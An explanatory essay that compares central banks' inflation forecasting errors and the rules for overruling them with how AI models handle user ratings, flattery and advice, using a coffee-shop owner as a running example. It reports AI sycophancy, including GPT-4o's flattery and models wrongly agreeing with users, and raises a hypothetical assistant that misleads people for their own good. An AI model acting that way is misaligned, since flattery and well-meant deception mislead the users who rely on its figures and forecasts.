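In September 2021, with American consumer prices rising by more than 5% a year, the typical Fed official expected inflation of 2.2% in 2022. Households surveyed by the New York Fed expected 5.3% over the following year. The Fed kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022. Inflation exceeded both forecasts, reaching 9.1% in June 2022. Households often overestimate inflation, so their closer forecast may have been partly luck, but they were also paying the higher prices every week.

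The Bank of England also underestimated inflation, which reached 11.1% in Britain in October 2022. A House of Lords committee reported the next year that witnesses blamed inadequate forecasting models and too little diversity of opinion at the Bank. In 2024 Ben Bernanke reviewed the Bank's forecasting at its request. He found that its forecasts had become much less accurate, but that other central banks and outside forecasters had done about as badly. He also criticized its outdated software and recommended that it publish more about what would happen if its main forecast were wrong.

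Neither review recommended returning control of interest rates to politicians, and independence probably made the mistake easier to correct. By July 2023 the Fed had raised its rate above 5%, which few politicians would have wanted to do. González-Páramo thinks central banks should explain the shocks they faced and admit they were wrong to think inflation was temporary.

AI models can make the same mistakes too, especially if their developers train them on similar data. Comparing the models won't reveal a shared mistake, but users may notice it because they see what happens after they follow the advice. Users also spotted GPT-4o's flattery within days, after OpenAI's tests had missed it. A developer that dismissed every complaint as pressure would lose this source of information.

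A trusted institution may also make the public less careful. In Dziuda and Pflueger (2026), *A Model of Politics and the Central Bank*, voters choose between a government whose competence they have seen and an unknown challenger. A central bank that strongly dislikes inflation limits the inflation that results from a poor government, so keeping that government does less harm. The bank also makes the challenger riskier, because it does less to protect jobs if the challenger turns out badly. Voters therefore re-elect weak governments more often. In 20 developed countries from 1980 to 1998, governments were 7.5 percentage points more likely to be re-elected when the central bank's mandate for stable prices was one standard deviation stronger, though Dziuda and Pflueger do not claim that this proves cause and effect. Someone who relies on an assistant to catch her mistakes could likewise stop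 looking for them herself.

### Overruling in the open

Some countries guard against a mistaken central bank by letting politicians overrule it openly. Susanne Lohmann's model of a conservative banker shows how the threat alone can be enough. In the model, the government suffers a penalty c, such as public embarrassment, if it overrules the banker.

Take the earlier inflation model, with λ = 0.5 for the public, λ = 0.1 for the banker and k = 4, and suppose people expect 0.4% inflation. Let π* be the inflation rate the government would choose if it took over. If the banker chooses π instead, the public's loss is higher by ½(1 + λ)(π − π*)², using the public's λ. The government therefore steps in only if:

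|π − π*| > √(2c / (1 + λ))

With c = 3, the government accepts a gap of up to 2 points between the inflation it wants and the inflation the banker chooses. After a shock of −3, the banker wants 0.7% inflation and the government wants 2.5%, so the government doesn't step in. After a shock of −10, the banker wants 1.3% and the government wants 4.8%. The banker chooses 2.8% to keep the government from stepping in, and output falls by 7.6% instead of 9.1%.

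Several laws resemble this model. The British Treasury can direct the Bank of England on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances". Its order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. Canada's finance minister, with the cabinet's approval, can give the central bank a written directive, which must be specific, cover a stated period and appear in the official gazette. In Australia, the government can set the policy itself, but the treasurer must give parliament the government's reasons and the central bank's statement of its position. In 2023, an official review recommended abolishing the Australian power, but parliament kept it. No government has used any of these three powers.

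Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, doubt that Lohmann's arrangement would work so well in practice. The government would have to choose precisely the banker's preferences and the penalty for overruling the banker. People would also have to believe that the government would overrule the banker in a crisis but not at other times. Nobody can define exactly what counts as a crisis, so a government could declare one just to get the interest rate it wants.

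A user's decisions about her own life need no such limits. She should be able to overrule an assistant at any time, without penalty and without giving a reason. Australia's requirement that the central bank's own view go on the record is still a useful comparison, because a user can reject an assistant's advice without making it pretend to agree with her.

### Whose judgement should govern what?

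Blinder points out that two Fed officials with identical forecasts can still want different interest rates because one cares more about unemployment and the other about inflation. Advice also mixes forecasts and values. "Should I open the shop?" is partly a question about money and partly about what the owner wants from her life, so an assistant should answer the two parts separately.

| Part of the advice | Example | Whose judgement should govern | What a bad rating may reveal |
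|---|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | The shop loses $3,140 a month on her figures | Whoever has the better evidence | A wrong sum or a misread question |
| Forecasts | Her chance of breaking even within a year | Whoever has the better record on similar forecasts | A local fact the assistant didn't know |
| Personal values | Whether running a café is worth her savings | The user | The assistant assumed the wrong goal |
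| Tone | Blunt or gentle, long or short | The user | The manner didn't suit her |

The user often knows more than the assistant about the facts of her own life, such as how many people already buy her cakes at the market. The assistant should give its forecast and let her decide how much risk to take, since some people may accept a 30% chance of success that others would refuse.

A developer could therefore train directly on users' approval when the answers being compared contain the same facts and forecasts. If one version of a verdict is gentle and another is blunt, users' ratings are the best evidence of which they prefer. But somebody must first check that the gentle version hasn't left out a fact, such as the rent.

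When the content differs, a bad rating is better used as a reason to review the answer. Suppose 100 users give answers a thumbs-down: 45 found an error or were misunderstood, 25 disliked the length or manner, and 30 disliked a correct verdict. If the developer ignores all 100 ratings, it loses 70 useful complaints, but if it trains on all of them, it teaches the assistant to soften 30 correct verdicts. A reviewer who can't see the ratings could check the answers to separate these cases. The review should also include some answers that got a thumbs-up, because most successful flattery will be among them.

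### Well-being instead of approval

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose in *Position* that developers offer at least one mode optimized for users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval. Users would opt in and choose a role for the assistant. A "concierge" does what they ask, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with them, and a "coach" challenges them. Immediate preferences would still guide work such as summaries and coding.

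To train such a mode, a developer could ask volunteers days or weeks later whether they regret a decision or have made progress. A cheaper method is to score each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as encouraging someone to consider another person's point of view. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's mixed romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable answer once, but a user who has heard it for several weeks may still be avoiding the truth.

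The obvious objection is paternalism, since someone has to decide what counts as well-being. Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the mode, see brief reasons when the assistant disagreed with them, and could overrule it or switch modes at any time. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people, and want auditors to examine these too.

Making the mode optional reduces the paternalism but also the benefit. In tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, models wrongly agreed most often with users who seemed closed to criticism, and those users may be the least likely to choose a coach.

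Optimizing for well-being could also give an assistant a reason to mislead people for their own good. It might exaggerate the risks of a coffee shop to save someone from losing her money, or play them down to keep her cheerful. Anderson and colleagues list truthfulness as a separate target, but it should probably be a limit that no gain in well-being can outweigh. Honesty also leaves less room for paternalism, because an assistant can report a monthly loss correctly without any theory of what makes a good life.

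### Should users decide what counts as flattery?

*Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews how researchers measure sycophancy. It identifies five approaches. One gives the model a description of the user, and another asks it "Are you sure?" None of the studies reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues recommend that researchers either ask people or use a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias".

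They also warn that tests with invented user profiles may not distinguish sycophancy from personalization. An assistant that recommends a simple espresso machine to a beginner and a complicated one to a professional has adapted its answer to each user without flattering either. People's opinions could help researchers decide less obvious cases.

Users' perceptions alone can't show whether an assistant is flattering them, though. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, many people described a flattering chatbot as objective or fair. Researchers could also ask someone with no stake in the conversation whether the assistant flattered the user. If only the outsider sees flattery, the user may have enjoyed it too much to notice. If only the user sees it, the assistant may have given a sound verdict in a gushing manner, and the manner is still worth fixing.

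### The owner goes ahead

Suppose an assistant tells the woman planning a coffee shop that she would lose $3,140 a month and have a 20% chance of breaking even within a year. She replies that she has wanted a café since childhood, can afford to lose her savings, and will sign the lease on Monday.

The assistant should help her. Her wishes may change its view of whether she should open the shop, but not the $3,140 or the 20%. It can repeat these figures once, then help with the lease without bringing them up again.

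It could also suggest how she could limit her losses. Blinder compares Congress's decision to give the Fed independence with Ulysses tying himself to the mast, and she can make a similar promise to herself. If she decides now to close the shop when her savings fall below $30,000, she would reach that point in the tenth month. She is free to reject this suggestion too.

If she gives the assistant a thumbs-down, the rating should not count against the sum or the forecast, because a reviewer would find the sum right and the forecast reasonable. If she complains that the assistant took four paragraphs to mention the loss, that complaint should count.

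A week later, she says that a nearby office has agreed to buy 30 coffees every weekday. Each coffee brings in $4.50 above the cost of ingredients, so over 22 weekdays a month the order adds $2,970 and reduces her monthly loss to $170. The assistant should change its figures and raise its estimate of her chances, because she has given it evidence.

Then she asks for a summary of the plan that leaves out the loss, to show her sister, who may lend her $20,000. Until now she has been risking only her own money, but her sister would share this risk. The assistant can write as warmly about the café as she likes, but it should include the $170 loss and explain that the loss would return to $3,140 if the office stopped buying.
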